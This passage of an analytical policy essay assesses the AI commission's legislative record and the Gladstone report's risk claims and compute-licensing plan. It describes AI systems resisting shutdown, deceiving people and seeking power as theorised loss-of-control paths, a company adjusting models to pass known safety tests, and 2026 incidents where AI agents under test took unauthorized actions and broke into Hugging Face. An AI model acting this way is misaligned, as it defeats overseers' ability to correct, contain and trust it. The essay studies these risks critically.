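Credit for the research resource is also hard to assign. Stanford HAI says it had "a leading role" in shaping the legislation, but the commission had recommended the same task force nine months earlier. Both could have contributed, because a provision with several backers is more likely to pass, but then neither can cite the result as evidence of its own influence alone.

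### Nineteen, 190 or a fifth?

Published counts of the commission's successes differ widely. The largest comes from The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a newsletter item that claimed "over 190 laws" had enshrined the recommendations in 2021 alone. The Batch credited Wired, but Simonite's Wired article doesn't contain that number. He wrote that, by the commission's own count, the defense act approved in December 2020 included 19 of its recommendations to Congress. The Batch also gave the figure of 19, attributing it to Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson.

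The figure of 190 laws is most likely a mistake for 19 recommendations. It isn't believable anyway, since the United States had few laws specifically about AI, as Simonite noted, and all 19 recommendations went into a single act.

Nineteen is therefore the number to use, but it is the commission's own count and a generous one, because Simonite's examples of the 19 include the Joint AI Center's new reporting line, which fell short of the original request. The count also does not cover the final report, which came out two months after the act became law.

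According to the third figure in circulation, Congress and the executive branch had carried out about 20% of the recommendations by December 2024. This figure covers nearly four more years than the 19 and includes executive action, so the two don't contradict each other. Its basis is unclear. One of the two references usually given for it, Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*, describes a law that President Biden signed on December 27, 2021, so it cannot support a claim about 2024. The other, the House AI task force's report, is from December 2024, so its date fits the claim.

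People also cite the 20% figure without listing the recommendations it covers or saying how much of a recommendation had to be carried out for it to count. The commission issued overlapping recommendations in several memorandums and a final report, so whoever made the estimate had to decide whether to count repeats. It is safer to treat the figure as a rough guess.

For comparison, Congress put 25 of the 52 legislative recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a similar body for cyber policy, into the same fiscal 2021 act, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2020). FDD also puts the usual rate of full adoption at about 31% for commissions that weren't created in response to a disaster. The NSCAI's 20% is lower, but the two figures probably don't measure the same thing.

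### The Pentagon has to answer

Section 247 of the fiscal 2022 NDAA required the secretary of defense to respond to each of the commission's recommendations, which could have settled what happened to those that concerned his department. According to the text in ETO AGORA, it also required him to brief the defense committees at least once a year on his progress, the programs involved and the funding for each.

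This was a more serious follow-up than most commissions get, but it had limits. The duty expired in December 2023. The reports went to the congressional defense committees, and the section did not require anyone to publish them or an outside auditor to check them. A department that did not want to change anything could also reply that the work was already under way.

The section largely did not apply to the most ambitious proposals, because the commission had addressed them to the White House, the civilian agencies or Congress.

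### Five proposals and their outcomes

The NSCAI wanted federal spending on civilian AI research to reach $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026, and the early steps seemed plausible. Agencies had requested $973 million for fiscal 2020, the commission recommended $2 billion for fiscal 2021, and President Trump's budget proposed doubling the spending by 2022. But an NDAA only authorizes programs, and separate appropriations laws have to supply the money. Congress had appropriated nothing near $32 billion a year when fiscal 2026 ended in September 2026. The government's tallies of civilian AI research stayed in the low billions in the years after the report.

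Congress was more willing to spend large sums on semiconductors than on AI research. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided more than $50 billion for the semiconductor industry, well above the roughly $35 billion the commission had suggested. A worldwide chip shortage and lobbying by manufacturers also pushed Congress to act, so the commission deserves only part of the credit. The chip money paid for factories in particular states, which legislators can point to, while AI research grants are spread thinly and take years to show results.

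The commission recommended a Digital Service Academy, an accredited university comparable to the military academies, where students would receive a subsidized education and then work for the government. Congress instead created a scholarship program with a similar name, the "Department of Defense Cyber and Digital Service Academy," in the fiscal 2023 NDAA. Students attend existing colleges and then owe the department a period of service. This is cheaper and quicker than building a campus, and it may train many of the same people. However, it serves one department, whereas the commission wanted technologists for the whole government.

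The commission recommended a **Technology Competitiveness Council**, a White House body chaired by the vice president that would settle disputes between departments over technology policy. Congress does not appear to have created it in any form. President Biden could have set it up without a law but did not. Another council may have seemed less urgent because Congress had just created similar bodies. The fiscal 2021 act put a National AI Initiative Office in the White House science office, with a committee to coordinate research across agencies, and provided for an "Industries of the Future Coordination Council." But these bodies lacked the key feature of the commission's design, the vice president as chair.

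The proposal for a national research infrastructure, which would give researchers outside the big companies shared computing power and data, got further than the commission's other civilian proposals. The Stanford HAI summary describes a task force of twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organizations. They had to plan who would own and govern the resource and how it would protect privacy. The task force delivered its plan in January 2023, and the National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later, nearly four years after the commission had asked for one.

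A pilot depends on what agencies and companies are willing to contribute. Members of both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act in 2023 to give the resource a permanent basis in law. The bill died when that Congress ended, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

**Human authority over nuclear weapons.** In its 2022 nuclear strategy, the Biden administration publicly committed to human control, as the commission had proposed. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress made it American policy in the fiscal 2025 NDAA that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

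This result is the closest of the five to what the commissioners proposed, although the understanding with China did not include Russia. It is also the one that cost nothing and changed no existing practice, so it is hard to tell whether the commission's advice made a difference. Congress wrote its provision as a statement of policy, with no penalty or inspection.

### Why safety advice led to softer law

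Proposals on AI adoption generally gave someone a new power or task. Under the fiscal 2021 act, the Pentagon had to find at least five uses for existing AI in its own management, try out commercial technology for them, and issue new guidance on direct hiring of AI specialists. The act's safety and ethics provisions were mostly requests for information. For example, the Pentagon had 180 days to assess whether it had the expertise to buy responsibly developed AI, and then had to brief Congress. The act did not specify what should happen if the Pentagon lacked that expertise.

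The most important exception was section 5301, which required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to write a risk management framework for AI. NIST published it in January 2023. The framework gives companies and agencies a common vocabulary for AI risk, but using it is voluntary.

In the fiscal 2023 act, Congress told the White House budget office to consider the commission's work when it wrote guidance on how federal agencies use AI (Stanford HAI, *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023*, 2022). The office did not have to follow the commission's advice.

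The commission's own safety advice was mild, so it would be unfair to blame Congress alone. The commission's March 2020 proposals on responsible AI consisted of training courses, an expert body, documentation strategies and self-assessments. The final report went further. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) lists the report's proposals for mandatory risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems, a stronger role for the federal privacy oversight board and a task force to recommend legal restrictions. But EPIC, which had sued the commission for its records, objected that the report proposed no substantive limits for Congress to enact. Ben Winters, an EPIC lawyer, told Simonite that the recommendations leaned heavily toward deploying AI rather than constraining it.

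Some of the commission's stronger ideas reached Congress. In November 2021, legislators were considering a full-time senior official for responsible AI in each national security agency and armed service, and formal privacy assessments for systems that affect people in the United States. These measures would have governed only how the government uses AI. The commission had not asked Congress to regulate the companies that build AI, so its 756-page report contained little that a legislator could use to draft such rules.

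### The commission's private successor

When the NSCAI closed, the government arranged to keep the commission's reports in an online archive called the CyberCemetery, according to ExecutiveGov (2021). Four days after the closure, Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private organization to carry on the work. He took the idea from the Special Studies Project of the 1950s, which Nelson Rockefeller sponsored and Henry Kissinger led.

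Much of the commission moved with Schmidt to the new group. Bajraktari became chief executive, Work joined the board of advisors, and Rigler stayed on as spokesperson, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The board also included Mac Thornberry, a former chair of the House Armed Services Committee and the namesake of the fiscal 2021 NDAA. Schmidt's family nonprofit funded the group, which covers AI and other emerging technologies and has studied their effects on the economy and society as well as on defense and intelligence.

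SCSP then published a long report on national competitiveness in 2022, a memorandum on options for governing AI in June 2023 and a report on generative AI that September. It also ran war games with the RAND Corporation, a research institute, about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In April 2025 it held a summit with the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created in the fiscal 2022 NDAA. In CNAS's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), Martijn Rasser, a technology policy expert, had called that commission the act's most consequential technology provision.

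Continuity is useful because a temporary commission normally disbands just when its recommendations need someone to explain and defend them, and the NSCAI's staff knew both the proposals and the legislators. But SCSP represents only itself and its funder. Schmidt was still investing in AI companies, including a Pentagon contractor, when he founded SCSP. Rigler said lawyers would closely monitor potential conflicts of interest.

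The change also undid what EPIC had won in court, because a private organization does not have to open its meetings or release its records, even when the same people give the same legislators much the same advice.

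## What did the Gladstone report claim, and on what evidence?

The Gladstone report claimed that advanced AI could soon cause disasters comparable to those from weapons of mass destruction, either because someone used it as a weapon or because its developers lost control of it. It also claimed that competition among a handful of companies was making both more likely. The report drew on published research, trends in computing, executives' public statements and more than 200 private conversations. The conversations were the newest evidence and the hardest for others to check.

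### How the State Department came to order it

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris ran an AI start-up before they began working on AI risk. They told VentureBeat that they began to worry in 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2, and became convinced in 2020 with the far larger and more capable GPT-3. To Jeremie Harris, GPT-3 showed that capability rose quickly with size and that the field was already far along that curve. The brothers left their company and spent the next year studying AI safety and briefing defense and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain.

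The officials tended to agree that the danger was real but say that another department should deal with it. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the brothers finally found a willing office in late 2021, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. Its staff already worked with other agencies on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Jeremie Harris briefed the bureau together with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who was then Gladstone's chief executive. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone, a company of four people, won the contract, worth $250,000 according to public records. The State Department did not tell TIME what it decided.

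The bureau had therefore heard Gladstone's case before it asked anyone to investigate the question. That is not improper, since agencies often learn what to ask for from the people who later bid. But both the bureau and Gladstone already took the risk seriously when the study began.

Before the action plan, Gladstone delivered a long background study, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), which sets out most of the technical case for the danger. Harris, Harris and Beall described their funding as a grant, whereas TIME calls it a federal contract. The department received the action plan on February 26, 2024, and the plan became public on March 11.

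TIME reported that the plan Gladstone delivered in February was 247 pages long, while other sources give 280 or 284 pages for the full report. None of these sources explains the difference. Gladstone may have added material before publication, or people may have counted the references and appendices differently.

### From bigger models to catastrophe

The argument starts from two observations in the 2023 survey by Harris and colleagues: the computation used to train the leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and larger models trained on more data were consistently more capable. They expected the trend to continue, so they judged it "very likely" that within three years AI systems would have at least some of the dangerous abilities they listed, which included carrying out catastrophic malware attacks, helping to design biological weapons and directing swarms of autonomous agents.

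Harris and colleagues also expected AGI to arrive soon, but they defined it inconsistently. In the action plan, an AGI must outperform humans in "all" the relevant domains. In the earlier survey, it had to do so in "all, or nearly all" of them, and elsewhere in the survey it only had to match human performance. A system could meet the looser definitions years before the strict one. This matters because they relied on company forecasts of AGI within about five years, and the companies may not have been forecasting the same thing.

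In the Gladstone report, catastrophic risk has no minimum level of harm and extends "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction." The phrase "extinction-level threat," which news outlets quoted widely, therefore describes the worst case, not the report's view of the most likely outcome.

Weaponization was the more familiar half of the Gladstone report's argument. The report warned about AI that finds unknown flaws in software, runs disinformation campaigns, helps design pathogens or controls swarms of robots. Egan's CNN article *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* quotes one of the report's examples, in which a user types a one-line command to crash the North American electric grid and the system does it competently. No AI system of the time could carry out such an attack from start to finish. The report argued that the early signs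 were visible and that waiting for proof would be dangerous.

They also thought misuse was getting cheaper. In the survey, they estimated that someone who obtained a powerful model could adapt it into a weapon for hundreds of dollars. Most of the expense is in the original training, which someone who steals a model or uses a published one doesn't have to pay for. A developer also can't recall a model after publishing its parameters. If someone later adapts such a model into a weapon, "you just take the damage," Edouard Harris told VentureBeat.

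**Loss of control** requires more steps. Developers train a system toward a goal they can measure, which may only approximate what they want. The survey gives the example of an OpenAI program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more points than finishing the race. A system may also learn a different goal from the one its developers trained it on, yet behave well enough in training that nobody notices.

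Some intermediate steps help an AI system achieve almost any goal. One is avoiding shutdown, since a system that is switched off achieves nothing. Others are gaining influence over its surroundings and deceiving people who might interfere. The Gladstone report argues that a more capable system will be better at finding such strategies. In a passage VentureBeat quotes, the report calls a misaligned AGI dangerous "simply because it is a highly competent optimizer."

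The full Gladstone report says that advanced systems built with current techniques "could behave adversarially to human beings by default," which is a much stronger claim than saying control might fail.

Competition links the two dangers. If the first company to build AGI takes most of the profits, each company has a reason to hurry, and any that slows down to improve safety risks losing to one that does not. The Gladstone report accepted that some companies spent money on safety out of genuine concern, but argued that the immediate rewards discouraged it.

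The Gladstone report also argued that weak security at frontier AI companies puts everyone at risk. It said many of their technical staff privately thought their employers could not stop a sustained attempt by a sophisticated attacker to steal their models. Without direct government help, the report said, such attempts would probably succeed, "if they have not already." If so, an American lead over China would be worth less than it looked, because China could steal the models instead of developing them.

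There was some public evidence at the time that people wanted to steal AI secrets. WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI* noted that the Justice Department had just charged a Chinese national with seeking to steal AI information for two Chinese companies. That case makes theft more believable, but it doesn't show that anyone had stolen a complete frontier model.

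### What the citations support

The executive summary opens with the claim that AI is creating risks like those of weapons of mass destruction. Harris and colleagues cite four sources for it: their own 2023 survey, the mathematical paper *Optimal policies tend to seek power*, a 2022 tweet about malware by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They cite only their survey for the warning about model theft.

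The mathematical paper is the most rigorous of these and the easiest to read too much into. Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain environments, the best strategy for most goals involves keeping options open, which they treat as a form of power. The theorem applies to idealized agents that always choose the best strategy. Real AI systems are trained imperfectly and do not reliably choose it, so the paper explains why power-seeking might emerge but does not show that it will.

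The statements by Clark and Amodei are some evidence because both men knew what their company was building. But they also had products to sell, and a reputation for building something immensely powerful can help a company raise money. TheStreet's Krietzberg, in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, quotes the Gladstone authors' warning that companies predicting AGI soon "may also face incentives to exaggerate their near-term capabilities."

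Krietzberg, who reviewed the full text, also found a passage on loss of control in which the Gladstone report says there is "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, or that it would behave safely. The report relies instead on theory, guided by experiments on weaker systems, and acknowledges that this approach has "significant limitations."

That concession seems at odds with their public statements. In the survey they had written of "a significant body of evidence" that systems beyond some unknown threshold might become hard to control, and Jeremie Harris told CNN that the evidence was growing and included empirical research. The statements can be reconciled, since experiments on existing models provide some evidence about later ones. But someone who heard only the interviews would think the case for loss of control was better established than Harris and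 his coauthors thought it was.

The lack of evidence in both directions leaves readers to decide how much to trust the theory, but it doesn't make the two possibilities equally likely. The theory may be enough to justify precautions for someone who thinks an irreversible disaster is even moderately plausible, though it doesn't establish that such systems would be hostile by default.

### Who talked to Gladstone?

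Gladstone AI spent thirteen months on the action plan and spoke to more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian government officials, employees of large cloud companies, people at AI safety organizations, and experts in security and computing. It describes its sources at the frontier companies as "formal and informal contacts," so some were speaking for their employers and others privately, perhaps without their employers' knowledge.

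In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said the team had tried to reach every important group with an informed opinion, from company leaders to skeptics of AI risk. The team spoke to policy and safety staff and to the people who make models more capable. They also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction tried to find flaws in their analysis and recommendations.

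Gladstone AI searched more widely than a few worried friends, but the responses can't be used to calculate what AI researchers in general believe, because Gladstone chose whom to approach, partly through existing contacts, and those people chose whether to answer.

Harris described another source of bias, apparently as a point in the report's favor. In TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, he said that the project had become "a de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid catastrophe. Worried employees had much more reason than contented ones to seek out such a project. Their accounts may well have included things that no survey would have uncovered, but they can't show how common the worry was.

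Many of these people had good reason to stay anonymous because, according to Harris, they feared losing their influence over important decisions if they went public. But readers can't tell how senior a source was, whether the source had seen the problem or heard about it, or whether two alarming quotations came from the same person. The report also doesn't name the sources' companies, so they could not answer specific accusations.

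How much this matters depends on the claim. One reliable witness is enough to show that something happened once. The table shows whether one witness would be enough to support each of four statements by the insiders, as TIME and CNN report them.

| What an insider or insiders said | What follows if they were right | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One company was adjusting models to pass safety tests whose questions it knew in advance | A pass at that company could be misleading | How many companies did this |
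| One company had too few measures to contain an AGI, though it expected to build one soon | That company was not following through on its own forecast | Whether its plans would have caught up in time |
| Publishing one next-generation model would be "horribly bad" because its persuasive powers could "break democracy" | Little, because this is a prediction | What tests, if any, the person had seen |
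| Many technical staff thought security could not stop a sophisticated thief | Theft was a serious concern inside the companies | How many people "many" is, and out of how many |

The claim about safety tests is probably the most useful one from the interviews. It is specific, the Gladstone report attributes it to an expert with "direct knowledge" of the company's practices, and an inspector could check it. It also fits a general argument that doesn't depend on an unnamed source. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

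The other statements would have been much more persuasive if the report had stated how many company employees were asked about security, how many thought it inadequate, and how many worked on security themselves. These counts would not have identified anyone. Without them, a skeptic can reasonably assume that the report contains the most frightening remarks from 200 conversations, and that most of the other interviewees were calmer. Even a reader who already had the same fears and found the quotations entirely believable might have no good reply to the skeptic.

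### The 4% to 20% estimate

The report's most widely repeated figure has the least evidence behind it. Gladstone AI privately asked some technical experts at frontier AI companies how likely they thought it was that, during 2024, an incident involving AI could have "global and irreversible effects." According to Egan, the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The report describes the estimates as informal and probably subject to significant bias.

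Only five to ten people answered. Edouard and Jeremie Harris's team had spoken to more than 200, so the estimate reflects the views of at most about 5% of them. Krietzberg reports that Harris gave the number in a post on X after publication. Harris added that the 20% answer was "slightly more anomalous," but that people working on the most advanced systems "gave higher numbers in every case."

If that pattern is real, the people with the best view of the technology were the most worried. But with so few respondents, one or two people's answers could have produced it by chance. It may also reflect which employees of the most advanced companies were willing to talk to Gladstone.

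The wording is also ambiguous. "Global and irreversible effects" need not mean mass deaths. By the report's own reasoning, publishing a powerful model is irreversible and its effects reach everywhere, so one respondent could have had that in mind while another might have been thinking of a pandemic. The word "could" is ambiguous too, because an incident that could lead to disaster is more likely than one that does. The claim that insiders saw up to a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2024 is therefore wrong unless it comes with the caveat that nobody knows what each of them meant.

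The Gladstone respondents' numbers look odd beside those from a larger survey. Fortune (2026) reports that the research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers in 2022, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control. Those answers were not about a single year, whereas the Gladstone respondents gave similar or higher figures for 2024 alone.

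If the risk stayed at 4% a year, the chance of at least one such event within ten years would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. At 20% a year, it would be about 89%. Either Gladstone's contacts were far more alarmed than most researchers, or they were thinking of much milder events than extinction. The second explanation seems more likely, given the question, but the answers alone aren't enough to confirm it.

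No AI disaster of this kind happened in 2024, but that is only weak evidence against the estimates, since even the highest one implied an 80% chance that the year would pass safely. The figures support only the claim that a few people with inside knowledge thought the near-term danger was far from negligible. That is worth telling a government, but it should not have been turned into a headline probability.

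### Critics of the premise

David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that there was "a lot of hype" around AI but also real threats. He approved of protecting the AI supply chain and thought the plan's five parts contained good ideas for policy. He doubted that AGI was close, pointing out that models at the time often invented facts and showed bias, and he wanted governments to pay attention to deepfakes, biased algorithms and self-driving cars as well. He also thought the plan's proposed international rules would be among the hardest ever to write.

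Other researchers reject the whole idea of extinction risk from AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised the White House on technology in 2021, said in 2023 that there was "no science" in it and that governments should deal with harms people were already suffering. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, said that the same people, funded by the billionaires who build the systems, alternate between selling AGI as utopia and as doom. Krietzberg quotes both in his article on the Gladstone report, but Venkatasubramanian spoke before the report existed and Gebru was talking about the wider debate.

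Gebru's point about money applies better to the study's evidence, much of which came from company executives and staff, than to its funding, which came from the State Department. Gladstone also had a commercial interest, since it sold briefings on AI to officials and its plan recommended that the government invest heavily in educating officials about AI. Beall left on the day of publication to start a political action committee for AI safety. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that he and his co-founders had set up Gladstone because the government needed advice independent of big technology companies and ideological groups. Readers cannot judge whether the claims are true from Gladstone's interests or its independence, but both are reasons to want the missing interview data.

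If AGI is impossible or very distant, most of the report's argument about loss of control loses its urgency. But a model doesn't need to surpass humans at everything to help an attacker write malware or to be worth stealing. Bader could therefore doubt the AGI forecast and still support several of the precautions. The Gladstone report acknowledged that regulation could "prove harmful" if AI developed more slowly than expected.

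### What the incidents of 2026 confirm

The warning that companies could not reliably contain their own systems looks much stronger now than it did in 2024. Fortune reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized actions during tests of their hacking abilities, some of which caused real harm or could have done so, and that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated. In the worst known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which closely resembles the swarms of autonomous agents on Gladstone's 2023 list. Gladstone was less accurate about where trouble would start, rating testing and internal use a "moderate" risk and public deployment a high one. The incidents do not confirm the report's worst claims,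 however. They killed nobody, and none met the report's narrow definition of loss of control, since the companies were able to stop and investigate. They also provide no evidence about whether foreign governments can steal models, because the AI systems themselves carried out the break-ins.

Insiders' worries are also easier to document now. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Fortune. The signatories were self-selected, as Gladstone's sources were, but we know how many there were. That month, seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned on catastrophic risk. The reviewers judged the companies' measures inadequate to stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from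 safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The evidence on competition is more mixed. In September, companies publicly asked for someone to slow the race, as one would expect if each felt unable to slow down alone. But the pauses show that a serious incident can outweigh the pressure to keep going. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, suspects the public appeals are partly for show. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

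## What would the Gladstone plan have required of AI developers?

Under the Gladstone plan, a company would have needed the government's permission to train an AI model above a certain size, and would have been barred from training one above a higher limit. It would have had to guard its most capable models against theft, and anyone who published the parameters of such a model might have gone to prison. The permanent version of these rules needed an act of Congress. The plan called for the executive branch to introduce an interim version first, out of concern that ordinary lawmaking would be too slow.

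### Five lines of effort

Harris and colleagues divided the plan into five "lines of effort." Only two, the interim safeguards and the licensing and liability regime, would have put direct legal duties on American developers.

| Line of effort | Main measures | Who would have to act | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Interim safeguards | An AI Observatory, an AI Safety Task Force, interim rules, controls on the supply chain | The executive, within one to three years | Safety and security duties, export limits |
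| 2. Preparedness | Working groups, training for officials, warning signs, contingency plans | The executive | None directly |
| 3. Safety research | Research funding, technical standards | The executive, with money from Congress | Standards that later rules could make binding |
| 4. Licensing and liability | A Frontier AI Systems Administration, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers | Congress, four or more years out | Licenses, a limit on training, lawsuits, prosecution |
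| 5. International rules | A treaty, an International AI Agency, joint supply-chain controls | The executive, with the Senate's consent to a treaty | Similar limits on foreign competitors |

In 2023 the same authors had judged it very likely that dangerous abilities would appear within three years, but the licensing law would take at least four. Until then, the interim safeguards would have had to provide most of the protection. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who shares many of the authors' fears, reviewed the full plan in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) and found that the interim rules were mostly the same as the permanent ones.

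It was doubtful whether the executive branch could impose these requirements. Gladstone AI listed four laws that might provide the authority, including the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, but conceded that they might not apply. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, from the legal research institute LawAI, similarly says of licensing in general that a comprehensive regime would probably need substantial new legislation, and that officials would have to rely on existing powers until then. The plan's fallback was to ask AI companies and cloud providers to comply voluntarily. Mowshowitz expected the big companies to refuse any voluntary pause without much stronger evidence of danger.

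The executive has since shown that it can take a model off the market without a new law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred anyone who was not a US national from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban even covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. The department lifted the ban less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The power to restrict who uses a finished model is narrower than the power to license its training, so the episode supports only part of what the plan assumed. It also shows that an administration can quickly drop an interim measure, which is a reason to put the permanent rules in a statute.

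The supply-chain controls centered on chips. According to TIME, the plan said that regulating the spread of AI hardware might be the "most important requirement" for long-term safety. It suggested that the government explore granting export licenses only for chips with built-in technology that could reveal their use in a large training run. GZERO Media quotes Jeremie Harris as saying such tools could also help verify treaties. The plan also said that overly strict controls give other countries a reason to build their own chip industries, and that the United States would then lose its leverage.

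The preparedness measures would have required nothing of developers, but they matter for the licensing rules because officials would have determined how much warning they needed before an emergency. The research measures would have funded alignment work and produced safety standards. Some of that work requires access to companies' unpublished models, and the government would have helped arrange and fund that access.

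The international measures would eventually have turned the domestic limits into treaty obligations. A new agency would have checked compliance, cloud companies would have reported large training runs, and the United States and its allies would have jointly controlled the supply of advanced chips. Mowshowitz thought this was the right goal but objected that the plan did not explain why China would sign, or what the allies would do if it refused.

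### Four tiers of computing power

The licensing agency, which the authors called the Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA), would have needed a way to decide which models to regulate before anyone had trained them. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but a developer knows roughly how much training compute it is about to use. The plan therefore sorted models mainly by compute. Its example regime had four tiers, which on Mowshowitz's reading began at these levels:

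| Training compute (FLOP) | Tier | Treatment in the example | A model in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²³ | 1 | Few or no restrictions | Most AI systems |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 2 | Some duties, including a test of ability | GPT-3 (2020) |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 3 | Strict safety and security duties; the developer must protect the parameters | GPT-3.5 (2022) |
| Above 10²⁵ | 4 | No training for now | GPT-4 (2023) |

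Each compute threshold is ten times higher than the one below it. A model trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP would also move up to Tier 3 if it scored 70% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. This rule would have covered some models that were more capable than expected from their compute.

The plan justified Tier 3 by the danger of theft, calling a leak of such a model's parameters irreversible and a possible threat to national security. It described models of Tier 4 size as too risky to build until someone could show that people would keep control of them.

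OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but Mowshowitz used an outside estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the Tier 4 limit. If that estimate is right, the example regime would have barred a model that had been on sale for a year. Google's Gemini Ultra would also have exceeded the limit. Later models exceed it by much more. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in 2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the limit.

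TIME instead described the example as a limit "just above" the compute used for GPT-4 and Gemini, which would have allowed both models. Edouard Harris later cited that description with approval in a comment on Mowshowitz's post, but did not dispute the post's figures. The plan may have used a lower estimate of GPT-4's compute, or TIME may have rounded. The figures from the plan's own chart are more specific, so they are probably the better guide to the example. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because either version would have made it illegal to train a model clearly larger than the best ones of early 2024.

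### Were the numbers a proposal?

Edouard Harris wrote that comment mainly to correct a misunderstanding. The numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations," he wrote, and were meant to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of thresholds. The field was moving so fast that any specific figure might soon be out of date, so the plan gave the agency wide freedom to set its own. The executive summary also says that regulators were expected to choose and update the thresholds.

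Mowshowitz accepted the correction but replied that people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway. He wrote that Gladstone AI should have repeated the warning wherever a reader might see a figure on its own, and picked examples it would have been willing to see enacted.

The plan recommended that Congress make it illegal to train models above some level of compute and require permission below that level. Harris is right about what the plan recommended, and the claim that Gladstone wanted to outlaw GPT-4 is overstated, but this correction concerns only where the compute limits would be set. An example in a government-commissioned plan also tends to become the starting point for negotiation, particularly when the plan offers no other figure.

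Mowshowitz also favors compute limits but suggested a much higher threshold for a ban. He would have started Tier 2 at 10²⁴ and Tier 3 at 10²⁶, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order already required companies to report their training runs. He thought 10²⁷ was the lowest realistic threshold for a ban and 10²⁸ was more likely, or 100 to 1,000 times the compute in Gladstone's example.

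### The breakout timeline

The Gladstone report based its example thresholds on an **AI breakout timeline**, rather than on a guess about the size at which a model becomes dangerous. It defines this timeline as the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch that matches the current state of the art. The phrase resembles "breakout time" in nuclear policy, the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb.

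A regulator would ask contingency planners how much warning they need. It would then set the limits so that a developer who broke the rules, starting with the resources they allow, would need at least that long to train a prohibited model. In Gladstone's example, the target was 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions.

By a rough calculation, the actor would need about 1,100 Nvidia H100 chips to reach 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in eighteen months. That is about 47 million seconds, so the chips would have to perform some 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when the plan came out, can perform about 10¹⁵ a second at best, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Meta alone expected to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

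Rules about models alone therefore cannot guarantee an 18-month delay. The government would also need to know who has thousands of chips in one place. In a June guide for Congress, Gladstone AI (2024) accordingly proposed licenses for hardware suppliers and data centers as well as model developers. Before starting to build a model, developers would also have had to demonstrate "with high confidence" that it would be safe. That is a very demanding standard, since the company itself stressed how little existing tests could establish even about finished models.

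The breakout timeline has an advantage over a bare compute limit because it ties the number to how long officials would need to respond, which they can discuss. It also shows why any fixed number is weak. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the breakout time for an actor with the same chips would fall from 18 months to six months after one year and two months after two years.

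### Why a fixed limit wears out

The same arithmetic applies to the tiers. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given ability after *t* years is the original amount divided by 3ᵗ. It falls to a tenth when 3ᵗ = 10, which gives *t* = log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP set in March 2024 would have had to fall to 10²⁴ by about April 2026 to keep developers from building models with the same abilities.

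Threefold a year is a fairly cautious assumption. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model 21 months after GPT-4. V3 did better on many tests with roughly a sixth of the compute, an efficiency gain of nearly threefold a year even if the two models are treated as equals. In Gladstone's example, GPT-4 would have been illegal, while V3 would have been in Tier 3, which a developer could train with permission. Some estimates of recent progress exceed tenfold a year, and at that rate a compute limit would lose most of its effect within a year.

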